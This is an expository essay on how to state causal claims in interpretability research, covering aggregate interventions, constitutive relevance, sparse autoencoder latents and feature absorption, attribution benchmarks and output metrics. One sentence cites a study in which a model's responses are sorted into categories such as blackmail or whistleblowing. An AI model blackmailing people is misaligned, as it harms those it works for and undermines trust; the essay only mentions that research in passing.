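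A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the researchers used a drug that raised only HDL, they would find a risk of 0.1, and the results would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total would have led to 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines consider a single number misleading here. They would accept the whole range, "can't tell", or an estimate based on how likely each way of changing the total is.

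Two neurons are enough to produce the same ambiguity in a network. Suppose both have an activation of 1, and the output is twice the first activation minus the second, so it starts at 1. A researcher then raises the mean of the two activations in a single run from 1 to 2.

| What moves | Activations | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron only | (3, 1) | 5 | +4 |
| Second neuron only | (1, 3) | −1 | −2 |
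| Both equally | (2, 2) | 2 | +1 |

Any two activations that add up to 4 have a mean of 2, so these are not the only possibilities. Even if neither activation can be negative, the output could be anything from −4, at (0, 4), to 8, at (4, 0). "Raising the mean activation to 2 raises the output" is therefore not a definite claim, unlike "Adding 1 to each activation raised the output by 1".

The same problem arises with attention. Suppose a head gives a total weight of 0.4 to "Mary" and "John", and a researcher raises it to 0.6. The extra weight could go to either name, with opposite effects on which one the model predicts. The weights at a position also add up to one, so the other tokens must lose a total of 0.2, and the result may depend on which ones lose it, just as the effect of an extra hour of exercise depends on what a person gives up to make time for it.

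Observing normal runs may not reveal that an intervention is ambiguous. Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that the temperature right beside a sensor usually matches the average temperature of the region, but heating the air around the sensor breaks the match. Similarly, if two neurons have equal activations on every normal input, each one equals their mean. When a researcher overwrites one of them, that neuron no longer equals the mean, and the experiment shows the effect of changing that neuron rather than of changing the mean in general.

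### When the ambiguity is harmless

How a researcher sets a total doesn't matter if everything that depends on the parts depends only on their total. In the two-neuron example, if the output were twice the sum of the two activations, raising the mean to 2 would raise the output by 4 in all three cases.

In one version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so setting the total to "medium" leads to a risk of 0.3 whether HDL or LDL is high. But another disease depends on HDL alone, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Setting the total therefore has a definite effect on heart disease but not on the other disease. Similarly, setting the mean of two activations might have a definite effect on one logit but not on a later neuron that depends on only one of them.

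Woodward requires a higher-level cause to have the same effect however its value comes about, and this requirement applies to aggregates too. The temperature of a gas meets it with respect to pressure, since almost any arrangement of molecules with the same temperature produces the same pressure. Woodward allows some exceptions, but each one makes interventions on the aggregate somewhat ambiguous.

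In medicine, two kinds of cholesterol would have exactly interchangeable effects only by coincidence. Spirtes and Scheines note that a standard assumption in inferring causes from data rules out such coincidences, so they have to modify the assumption. In a transformer, heads in the same layer are interchangeable in this way because of the architecture, since later layers read only the sum of their outputs from the residual stream. If the output vectors of A and B both change but their sum doesn't, everything after that layer in the forward pass stays the same. Setting a layer's entire output vector therefore has a definite effect on the rest of the pass, however the heads might have produced it.

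Setting only the layer's contribution to one logit does not determine the layer's full output. A contribution of 8 to the "Mary" logit fixes one weighted sum of the thousands of numbers in that output, and many different vectors give the same sum. Later layers may respond differently to those vectors.

A researcher can test whether an aggregate is safe to use by keeping it fixed and changing its parts. Moving the two neurons from (1, 1) to (2, 0) leaves their mean at 1 but, with the original weights, raises the output from 1 to 4, so the mean is the wrong variable for this output. If many such changes leave the output unchanged, that is good evidence that the aggregate is enough, at least for that output and the inputs tested.

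### Mechanisms and their components

Some wholes are not sums, such as the process by which a model completes a sentence with "Mary". That process may involve many heads and MLPs, but a head isn't part of it just because it is in the network. Similarly, a car's hubcaps are parts of the car but don't help it run. Philosophers use the term "constitutive relevance" for the relation between a mechanism and the parts that contribute to its working.

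In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a test for this relation. A part is a component of a mechanism if intervening on the part changes what the mechanism does, and intervening on what the mechanism does changes the part. Neuroscientists run experiments in both directions. Damage to the fusiform gyrus, a brain region, can leave people unable to recognise familiar faces, and showing people faces increases activity there. In a language model, a researcher might find that ablating a head makes the model choose the wrong name, and that the head's output changes when the model has a name to choose.

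Critics object that interventions on a mechanism can't do what Craver's test requires. In Woodward's theory, an intervention that tests whether X causes Y must not affect Y except through X. But if recognising a face consists partly of activity in the fusiform gyrus, then changing that activity also changes the process of recognition. In *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms*, Felipe Romero calls such interventions "fat-handed", meaning that they change more than their target. Chemotherapy is fat-handed because it kills healthy cells as well as cancer cells. A better drug might spare the healthy cells, but no better instrument could separate a mechanism from its components. For example, pushing a tyre also moves its rubber molecules, because their movement is part of the tyre's movement.

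Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that if Craver's test uses Woodward's theory, it implies either that nothing is ever constitutively relevant to anything or that constitution is a form of causation. They modify the theory to avoid both results, but find that experiments then can't provide evidence of constitution, so they add a criterion that treats fat-handedness itself as indirect evidence. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, describe a later version, which holds that constitution best explains why nobody can break the link between changes in a mechanism and changes in its components. This kind of evidence is weakened by the fact that researchers may also fail to separate two things because their tools are crude, as with chemotherapy.

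Defenders of mutual manipulability have questioned whether the objection applies. Gualtiero Piccinini, in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, argues that the critics rely on Woodward's definition of an intervention, although Craver had written his own. He says experimenters intervene on a mechanism's input, which affects its components, and the components affect one another and produce its output. In his view, the components still constitute the whole, but the experiments work through ordinary causes. Beate Krickel, who defends a version of Craver's test, replied in the discussion below the post that Craver's own definition also rules out interventions that change both variables directly. Krickel seems right, since the definition's first condition is that an intervention on a component must not change the mechanism's behaviour directly. This doesn't undermine Piccinini's description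 of the experiments, because that description doesn't depend on Craver's exact wording.

Krickel also explained why relaxing the definition isn't enough. If Craver's test let an intervention change the lower-level variables that realise its target, as Woodward does, researchers would have to know which parts are components before they could tell whether their intervention was allowed. But the test was supposed to identify those components. Krickel's own proposal relies on the mechanism and its components changing at different times. It works for an engine and the movement of a car, but Krickel admits that it may not work for the turning of the wheels.

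Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that the critics conflate questions that need separate answers. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, accepts part of what the critics wanted to avoid and concludes that an important subset of the relations between levels of a mechanism is causal.

Woodward raises a different problem, using the nerve cell from the voltage-clamp experiments. The ion channels also affect the voltage across the membrane, so the two seem to pass Craver's test, which would then count a causal relation as constitutive. Requiring the component to be a part of the whole excludes many feedback loops, but not this one, because the channels are parts of the membrane.

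Piccinini's approach is the easiest to use for claims about networks, because researchers can overwrite a prompt, a head's output and a logit separately. Suppose that changing "Mary" to "Anna" in the prompt changes head A's output, and that the model no longer prefers the right name when A is ablated. A researcher can then report that the prompt affects A and that A affects the logits, but would be mistaken to add that the naming process caused A to become active, because A's activity may be part of that process.

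These two results don't show that A carries the name. A might respond to "Anna" because the token is different, while ablating A might disturb the output for an unrelated reason. A stronger test is to patch A's output from the run with "Anna" into the run with "Mary". If the logit for "Anna" rises and the logit for "Mary" falls, then the change that the prompt made in A also affects which name the model picks. If neither logit moves, A may still affect the output in some other way, but the experiment gives no reason to think that it passes on the name.

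## Neurons, directions and learned features that overlap

A head's output, like any other activation, is a list of numbers. Researchers report the numbers one at a time, measure the whole list along chosen directions, or rewrite it as a sum of features that a sparse autoencoder has learned. These descriptions can all be accurate, but they describe the same activation, so a paper that takes causes from more than one of them can count one influence several times.

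### One activation described twice

Suppose an activation has two entries, (3, 1), and the output Y is their sum, 4. If each entry is a neuron, the first contributes 3 and the second contributes 1. The same activation can also be written as 2.25f + 1.25g, where f = (1, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8) are directions of length one. A unit of f adds 1 to the output and a unit of g adds 1.4, so the two directions contribute 2.25 and 1.75, which also sum to 4.

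A table that listed both neurons and both directions would give a total of 8 for them. This is the same mistake as listing an attention layer alongside its heads. It is easier to miss, though, because a diagram of the network shows which heads belong to a layer but not how much a learned direction overlaps with a neuron.

Although f is the first neuron's direction in both descriptions, it contributes 3 in one and 2.25 in the other. The first entry of g is 0.6, so 1.25g supplies the remaining 0.75. How much f contributes depends on which other directions are in the list, so a report that gives a figure for f should also give the rest of the list.

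### Readings and coefficients

"The amount of f in an activation" can mean two things. The reading along f, also known as the projection, is the activation's value along f, calculated as in the first section. For (3, 1), the readings are 3 along f and 2.6 along g. The coefficients are the amounts of f and g that add up to the activation, here 2.25 and 1.25. If a is the coefficient of f and b is the coefficient of g, then:

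reading along f = a + 0.6b

reading along g = 0.6a + b

The 0.6 is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If they were at right angles, the cosine would be 0 and each reading would equal its coefficient.

Suppose the politeness of an answer depends on the reading along f, and its formality on the reading along g. A researcher who wants a more polite answer adds 5f to the activation. The reading along f rises by 5, but the reading along g also rises by 3, even though the coefficient of g stays the same. To keep formality unchanged, the researcher has to move along f − 0.6g, which is (0.64, −0.48). Adding this vector raises the reading along f by 0.64 and leaves the reading along g unchanged, so the researcher has to add 7.81 times the vector to raise the reading along f by 5.

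| Edit | Activation | Readings along f and g | Coefficients of f and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 3 and 2.6 | 2.25 and 1.25 |
| Add 5f | (8, 1) | 8 and 5.6 | 7.25 and 1.25 |
| Add 7.81(f − 0.6g) | (8, −2.75) | 8 and 2.6 | 10.06 and −3.44 |

Both edits raise the reading along f from 3 to 8. If Y is still the sum of the entries, the first edit raises Y by 5 and the second raises it by only 1.25. Readers can't tell from "We increased f by 5" which change in Y to expect, so researchers should report whether they held g's coefficient or g's reading fixed. The second edit also moves the activation a distance of 6.25 instead of 5, so the activation is more likely to leave its normal range.

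Although f and g overlap, their readings are distinct variables, because for any pair of values, some activation has both. Adding a third direction, such as h = (0, 1), makes the set of readings dependent. The reading along g always equals 0.6 times the reading along f plus 0.8 times the reading along h, so nobody can set the readings along f and h to 3 and 1 and the reading along g to 5. Any two of the three readings are independently fixable, but all three together are not, as with two logits and a probability.

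### More directions than dimensions

Many researchers think that language models use overlapping directions all the time. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes the hypothesis that a model represents concepts as directions and fits in far more concepts than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is known as superposition. Vectors with two entries can point in only two directions at right angles to each other, but vectors with thousands of entries can point in a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles. If the cosine between two directions is 0.1, adding 5 units along one raises the reading along the other by 0.5. This interference does little harm as long as only a few of the concepts occur at once.

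Superposition would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover the underlying directions. It takes an activation x and computes:

c = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_m d_m + b_dec

The encoder, on the first line, multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a learned vector, and applies a function σ that turns most of the results into zeros and leaves none negative. The decoder, on the second line, multiplies each coefficient cᵢ by a learned direction dᵢ and adds everything up, along with another learned vector, to get x̂, an approximation of x. Researchers call each coefficient and its direction a latent, to keep what the autoencoder has learned apart from the property that it may represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025)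 give the quantity that training tries to minimise. Its main terms are:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(c)

The first term is the approximation error. S(c) penalizes using many latents or large coefficients, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some designs limit the number of active latents instead.

The dictionary usually has more latents than the activation has numbers. For *RAVEL*, a test of interpretability methods, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on activations of 4,096 numbers from the language model Llama 2 7B. In a dictionary like this, many settings of the coefficients give the same activation. With f, g and h as the dictionary:

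(3, 1) = 3f + h = 2.4f + g + 0.2h = 2.25f + 1.25g

If the penalty is the sum of the coefficients, it is 4, 3.6 and 3.5 for these settings, so training favours the last one. This preference comes from the autoencoder's training, not from the network, whose later layers receive (3, 1) in every case.

A researcher can set the three coefficients to any values, because the decoder will turn any values into a vector, but the network has only two numbers to set. Changing the coefficients of f, g and h from 3, 0 and 1 to 2.25, 1.25 and 0 switches g on and h off but leaves the vector the same, so nothing later in the run changes. In the autoencoder for Llama 2, there are at least 12,288 independent ways to change the coefficients without changing the activation, if coefficients can be negative. A researcher can therefore set all the latents freely in the autoencoder's description but not in the network.

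It is safest to describe an experiment on a latent by stating how it changed the activation, such as "we subtracted 1.25 units of direction g". This also guards against a problem with replacing x with the autoencoder's approximation x̂. The network loses whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and the output may change for that reason alone. Chanin and colleagues avoid this by adding the missing part back. Attribution graphs, which trace an output back through many latents, also depend on the choice of dictionary.

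### When a general feature goes missing

Larger dictionaries tend to have more specific latents, and a single latent in a small dictionary can be replaced by several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues recount a well-known case in which a small autoencoder had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger one had separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII within base64. Chanin and colleagues found a similar split in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. One latent was for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another was for tokens that start with a capital "L". They don't consider this a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to identify.

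Starting with a capital "L" and starting with the letter L are not distinct properties, but the directions that represent them can be distinct, since a researcher can add either one to an activation without the other. However, when a feature splits, the directions of the resulting latents often share a component. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that when a latent for punctuation splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, each new direction still includes the direction for punctuation. Ablating the comma latent therefore also removes some of the punctuation component, and its effects may not be specific to commas.

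Feature absorption is harder to spot. A latent appears to represent a general feature, but it is zero on some inputs where it should be active, because a more specific latent is active instead. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + t, where s and t are unit vectors at right angles, s represents "starts with S", and t represents everything else about the word. An autoencoder could represent this activation with two latents, one for s and one for t, whose coefficients add up to 2, or with a single latent along s + t, whose coefficient is 1.41. The second solution is just as accurate and has a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The latent for "starts with S" is then active for "sun" and "sand" but not for "short".

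Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in artificial data. They generated activations from four known features at right angles and trained an autoencoder with four latents on those activations. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature occur only when another, more general feature was also present. The general feature's latent was now zero whenever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent had become a sum of both features' directions.

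They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. They prompted the model for the first letter of a word, and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect the letter from the activations. In one autoencoder, latent 6510 tracked "starts with S" fairly well but was zero for "short", where latent 1085 was active instead. Latent 1085 overlapped only slightly with the probe's "starts with S" direction, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of 6510's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating 1085 lowered the logit for "S", relative to the other letters, far more than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

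This second ablation makes the case convincing because it shows which part of the latent mattered. The case also shows how absorption can lead to false causal claims. Ablating latent 6510 on "short" can't change anything, since the latent is already zero. A researcher who tested only that latent might conclude that the model ignores the first letter of "short", when the same information reaches the output through latent 1085.

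All the autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues tested had some absorption, and those with more latents or fewer active at a time had more. Their measure probably misses cases, because it counts only those where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has moved the information about the letter to another position and ablating latents at the original token has little effect.

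### No single correct dictionary

If a larger dictionary only divided the latents of a smaller one more finely, researchers could treat the largest available dictionary as the full list of causes. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured whether the approximation of the activations improved. Latents with no close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve it, because they added information the smaller one had missed. For example, 657 latents in the 1,536-latent autoencoder had no close match in the 768-latent one. Latents with a close match tended to make the approximation worse, because they duplicated information already there. The researchers had to remove the old versions when they added the new ones, and anyone who lists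 causes from two dictionaries has to remove the same kind of duplicates.

Leask and colleagues then tested whether the latents in a large dictionary could be broken down further. They trained a second autoencoder, with a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", on the directions of 49,152 latents. It used an average of four meta-latents per latent. A latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital "E". Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

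These results are good evidence against treating the latents of a large dictionary as indivisible. They are weaker evidence that the meta-latents are the real units, because the second autoencoder also had to build each direction from few parts, and it captured only about 55% of the variation in the directions. Leask and colleagues reasonably conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task, but a causal claim about "the Einstein feature" should then name the dictionary it comes from. Because that latent's direction includes some of the direction for "scientist", ablating it does not test the effect of Einstein alone.

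### Hierarchical dictionaries

In 2025, Bussmann and colleagues showed that a change in training could prevent much of the absorption. Their Matryoshka autoencoder contains several nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to approximate the activation by itself. The one they trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has five dictionaries, made up of the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. If the smallest dictionary contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short", the "starts with S" latent has to be active on "short", because no other latent in that dictionary represents the first letter.

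They compared it with an ordinary autoencoder that also averaged 40 active latents per token. The absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and the number of latents needed for each first letter fell from three to one. But the share of variation that the autoencoder captured fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. Those drawbacks seem small for anyone who wants to make claims about general features.

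*Feature Hedging* (2025) later found that the repair was incomplete because the small inner dictionaries have a problem of their own. When an autoencoder has too few latents to separate features that occur together, it mixes some of the specific feature into the general latent. Absorption has the opposite effect on the encoder, subtracting some of the specific feature. In a toy model, the right weighting of the nested dictionaries made the two errors nearly cancel, and reweighting also improved several scores on real models. But errors that cancel in one setting may not cancel in another, so this is less reassuring than removing either one.

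*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next. *Tree SAE* (2026) adds that earlier hierarchical designs don't identify which latent is the parent of which, and that pairing latents by similarity can match two latents when neither is a special case of the other. A researcher would need to know these parent-child relations to avoid listing a general feature and its special case as separate causes.

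Other designs change the autoencoder's training objective. One penalises directions that are too similar. *C²R* (2026) argues that absorption is a fault in when latents are active, which similar directions reveal only indirectly, and it penalises redundant activity instead. *Tree SAE* reports that another design, based on the matching pursuit algorithm, recovered a hierarchy in toy data. But *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data with known features, found that this design captured more of the variation when superposition was high, which suggests that it may be fitting interference rather than features. The same tests showed that autoencoders generally tend to combine features that often occur together into a single latent, which improves the approximation but makes the latent a worse guide to each feature.

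In June 2026, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues compared several designs on images in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They set out requirements for a good hierarchy. For example, a latent for tennis should be active whenever a latent for tennis rackets is, and should tend to be more active when the racket latent is. Ordinary absorption breaks the first requirement. In what they call a soft form of absorption, the tennis latent stays active but weakens as the racket latent gets stronger, which breaks only the second. They found that both forms still damaged the hierarchies. A check for latents that are wrongly zero would miss the soft form, even though ablating the tennis latent would then remove only part of the information about tennis.

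### Testing whether a feature isolates one attribute

A researcher can also test directly whether changing a feature affects only what it is supposed to represent. *RAVEL* does this for attributes of a city such as its continent, country and language. The researcher runs a model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the supposed continent feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. If the feature represents the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The researcher then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

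Huang and colleagues call the share of successful changes the Cause score and the share of other attributes that stay the same the Iso score. They average the two scores for each attribute, then average the results across attributes to get the overall score. They tested Llama 2 7B on entities and on prompt wordings that the methods had not seen in training.

| What the method replaces | Score on new entities (%) | Score on new prompts (%) |
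|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Directions of greatest variation (PCA) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from an adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, with training on isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| The same, with training on isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

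These scores are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that did nothing would score about 50% by never changing the target attribute and always leaving the others alone. The autoencoder scored slightly lower. The most successful method, distributed alignment search, learns directions by training on the results of interventions, and it did best when its training also rewarded leaving the other attributes unchanged. It had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of task it was tested on, though the test used new entities or new prompts.

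A method can also score low because of how the model represents the attributes. None of the five methods that learned from labelled examples could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent were separable. The model may have no directions for country and language that can be set independently. In that case, "the country feature caused the answer" would be too specific, because every available intervention on the country also changes the language. The failure of five methods supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because another method might succeed.

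The second track of the MIB benchmark uses a broader set of tasks. Mueller and colleagues start with a simple causal model of how a language model might do a task. For multiple-choice questions, one variable in the causal model is the position of the right answer in the list. They replace a variable's value with its value from another input and make the matching replacement in the network. The score is how often the causal model and the network then give the same output. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B as percentages, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

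| What the method replaces | Position of the answer | Carried digit in addition | Continent of a city | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 43 (69) | 30 (36) | 48 (64) | 49 (57) |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 48 (57) | 32 (46) | 64 (70) | 48 (56) |
| Directions of greatest variation (PCA) | 55 (74) | 33 (45) | 63 (65) | 51 (62) |
| Selected neurons | 56 (76) | 33 (45) | 63 (65) | 50 (64) |
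| Directions from distributed alignment search | 79 (96) | 31 (37) | 75 (84) | 57 (67) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder latents are no better than neurons for this purpose. The comparison is fairly fair because they used the same procedure to select neurons and latents. For the position of the answer, latents scored 8 points lower than neurons in Gemma 2 2B but only 1 point lower in Llama 3.1 8B.

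The autoencoders in both benchmarks predate the Matryoshka design, so these scores don't show how well hierarchical dictionaries isolate an attribute. Bussmann and colleagues ran a related test. They ablated the latents for one category and checked whether a classifier for that category got worse while classifiers for other categories did not. Matryoshka latents did considerably better than the alternatives. But the classifiers were separate programs that read the activations, so the test measured which information the ablation removed, not whether the language model's answers changed.

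The carried digit is the hardest variable in the table, with no method scoring above 46% at any layer. Better features might raise the score, but the simple causal model could also be wrong. If Gemma 2 2B adds numbers without computing a carried digit, the network has no such variable to find, whichever dictionary is used.

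## Choosing how specific the cause and the output should be

A researcher can describe a feature in a run as active, as strongly active, or as having a value of 2.37. They can likewise describe the output as the name of a city, as "Paris", or as a probability of 0.50 for "Paris". All of these descriptions can be true of one run, but an experiment may support a causal claim stated in some of these terms and not in others.

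### Refining a variable

Suppose a model answers "bread" when a certain feature is at 0, "Rome" when it is above 0 and at most 2, and "Paris" when it is above 2. Halpern and Hitchcock call a variable X′ a refinement of X if, for each value of X, there is a set of values of X′ such that X has that value exactly when the value of X′ is in the set. The feature's exact value is a refinement of "active or inactive", because "active" corresponds to every value above 0. It is also a refinement of "strongly active or not", if "strongly" means above 2.

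A modeller needs a finer variable when the coarser one can't predict every effect of interest. With the stuck door, "a hard push or not" predicts whether the door opens but not whether the alarm goes off. Similarly, "strongly active or not" predicts whether the model answers "Paris" but not whether it names a city. A variable with the values "inactive", "weakly active" and "strongly active" predicts both. Knowing the exact activation wouldn't improve either prediction, though it might help predict a third output, such as the probability of "Paris".

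A variable can also have too few values. Halpern and Hitchcock describe soldiers who always obey the highest-ranking officer. A sergeant and a major both order them to march. If each officer's variable has only the values "march" and "no order", the model can't represent conflicting orders, so it can't show that the soldiers would obey the major if the orders conflicted. Likewise, if two heads both favour "Mary", a researcher who wants to know which one later layers follow has to make the heads favour different names.

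A more specific and a less specific version of one variable can't be cause and effect, because the feature can't be at 2.37 and inactive at the same time. The two variables about Martha's "hello" had the same problem. Nor can the two versions be rival causes. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) illustrates this with a car crash. A wet road and an angry driver are separate causes, since either could have been present without the other. But if the car took the bend at 50 mph, "it was going 50" and "it was going over 30" describe the same speed, and it makes no sense to ask which contributed more. A table that ranks "feature active" against "feature strongly active" wrongly treats them as rival causes. Changing the feature from 2.37 to 0 changes both, so the table would report one effect twice. A researcher can still find out which description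 predicts the answer by trying values in between. For example, if the answer is "Rome" when the feature is at 1, being active is not enough for "Paris".

### Measuring the effect of one patch

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.50 and "Rome" 0.20, with the other 0.30 going to answers that aren't cities. A patch moves "Paris" to 0.30 and "Rome" to 0.40 and leaves the rest unchanged. The effect on "Paris" is −0.20, but the effect on "a city" is zero because the two cities still add up to 0.70. A paper could correctly report either number, but it would be false to say that the patch affects whether the model names a city, or that it has no effect on the answer.

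Researchers mostly measure such changes in one of three ways. The simplest is the change in a probability. Another is the change in the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In the example it goes from ln(0.50/0.20) = 0.92 to ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29, a change of −1.20. The third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution before the patch, p, with the one after it, q:

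D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Answers whose probability stays the same add nothing to the sum, so here it is 0.50 ln(0.50/0.30) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.40), or about 0.12.

Two more patches show how much the measures can differ. Suppose the answers that aren't cities are "bread", with probability 0.20, and "the", with probability 0.10. One patch halves the probability of each city and raises the probabilities of the other answers in proportion. The other patch leaves the cities' probabilities unchanged and moves 0.15 from "bread" to "the".

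| Patch | Change in probability of "Paris" | Change in probability of a city | Change in logit difference, "Paris" minus "Rome" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 0.20 from "Paris" to "Rome" | −0.20 | 0 | −1.20 | 0.12 |
| Halves "Paris" and "Rome" | −0.25 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Moves 0.15 from "bread" to "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

A change in the logit difference supports the claim that a patch made the model favour one answer over another, but the model may have become less likely to give either. A change in probability supports the claim that the model became more or less likely to give a particular answer, but doesn't show which other answers gained or lost. A KL divergence above zero supports only the claim that the distribution changed. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that KL divergence doesn't show whether the change was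 towards or away from the answer of interest, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. The last patch in the table causes such irrelevant shifts, and its KL divergence is higher than that of the patch that swaps the cities.

Divergence is still useful when there are many outcomes and no particular pair to compare. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used it where a model's response could fall into several categories, such as blackmail or whistleblowing. When the model was deciding whether to interview a job candidate, the paper used the signed change in the probability of "yes".

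Probabilities can also mislead near zero and one, where raising and lowering a logit by the same amount change the probability by very different amounts. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.01, raising its logit by 2 increases the probability to about 0.07, while lowering it by 2 reduces the probability to about 0.001. A component that lowers the logit can therefore look much less important than one that raises it equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that probability can overlook such negative components. In its tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, probability also gave more weight than logit difference to the last token of the sentence's subject. The ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference in one version of the experiment, and 1.74 and 0.77 in another.

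Some papers count only how often a patch flips the model's answer. That count suits a claim about which answer the model gives, but it misses smaller changes. If a patch moved "Paris" to 0.36 and "Rome" to 0.34, the top answer would stay the same even though the logit difference had shrunk by 94%. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) treats this percentage as a better measure of how well a patch works than the count of flips.

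The choice of measure doesn't always affect which components look important. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with similarity to an internal vector on one task in Llama 3.1 8B, and both measures identified nearly the same heads and neurons. This agreement gives some confidence about where the effect is, at least for this task, but two measures can agree on an effect's location and still support different claims about what the effect is.

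### Matching the cause to the effect

When several descriptions of a cause are accurate, researchers need a reason to prefer one. The best-known proposal is proportionality, which requires describing a cause in exactly as much detail as the effect depends on. It comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo's "Mental Causation" (1992), and philosophers have used it to answer the causal exclusion argument, which threatens to show that mental states cause nothing. In Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet chip. It would also have pecked at a crimson chip, so "the chip was red" describes the cause better than "the chip was scarlet".

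Woodward applies the idea to variables. On his account, a cause variable should give the conditions for each value of the effect and make no distinctions that leave the effect the same. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, compares the variable "red or not red" with one that has a separate value for every shade. Both are causally relevant to pecking, but only the first is proportional to it, since changing the chip from taupe to cyan doesn't change whether the pigeon pecks. In the feature example, "active or inactive" is proportional to whether the model names a city, and "above 2 or not" is proportional to whether it names Paris, but the feature's exact value is proportional to neither.

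Some philosophers, including McDonald, treat proportionality as a condition for being a cause, while others treat it as practical advice about explanation. The second, weaker view seems enough for research on networks. Lowering the feature from 2.37 to 0 changes the answer, and the claim "the value 2.37 led to 'Paris'" is only more specific than it needs to be.

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality can't pick out the right level, because Woodward's theory accepts almost anything that can take two values as a variable. One such variable has only the values scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so changes in this variable correspond to changes in pecking just as closely as changes in "red or not red" do. Many patching experiments also compare only two values. If a researcher tests a feature only at 2.37 and 0, then "2.37 rather than 0", "above 2" and "active" all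 describe the cause in ways that fit the results equally well.

Requiring the cause variable to cover every way the effect might come about or fail to would exclude the scarlet–cyan variable, but Franklin-Hall shows that this requirement is too strong. The pigeon would also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. The best variable would then have the values "red, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these", which explains very little about why the pigeon pecked on this occasion.

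She then considers adding a preference for stable relations, which hold under a wide range of background conditions. Pecking at red requires light, and pecking at food may require moving air to carry the smell. The long list depends on all of these conditions, so it is less stable than "red" alone. But a modeller can build the conditions into the variable, as in "red in good light, or food in moving air", and so on. The new variable matches pecking, covers every case and depends on no background conditions, yet it is even less informative. A claim that the model output "Paris" because its activations were in one of the states that lead to "Paris" would be uninformative in the same way.

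Franklin-Hall concludes that Woodward's theory needs a further limit on variables. One candidate is to allow only natural properties, in Lewis's sense. Another, from the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can already manipulate. Campbell's proposal would rule out little in a neural network, where anyone with the weights can overwrite any activation.

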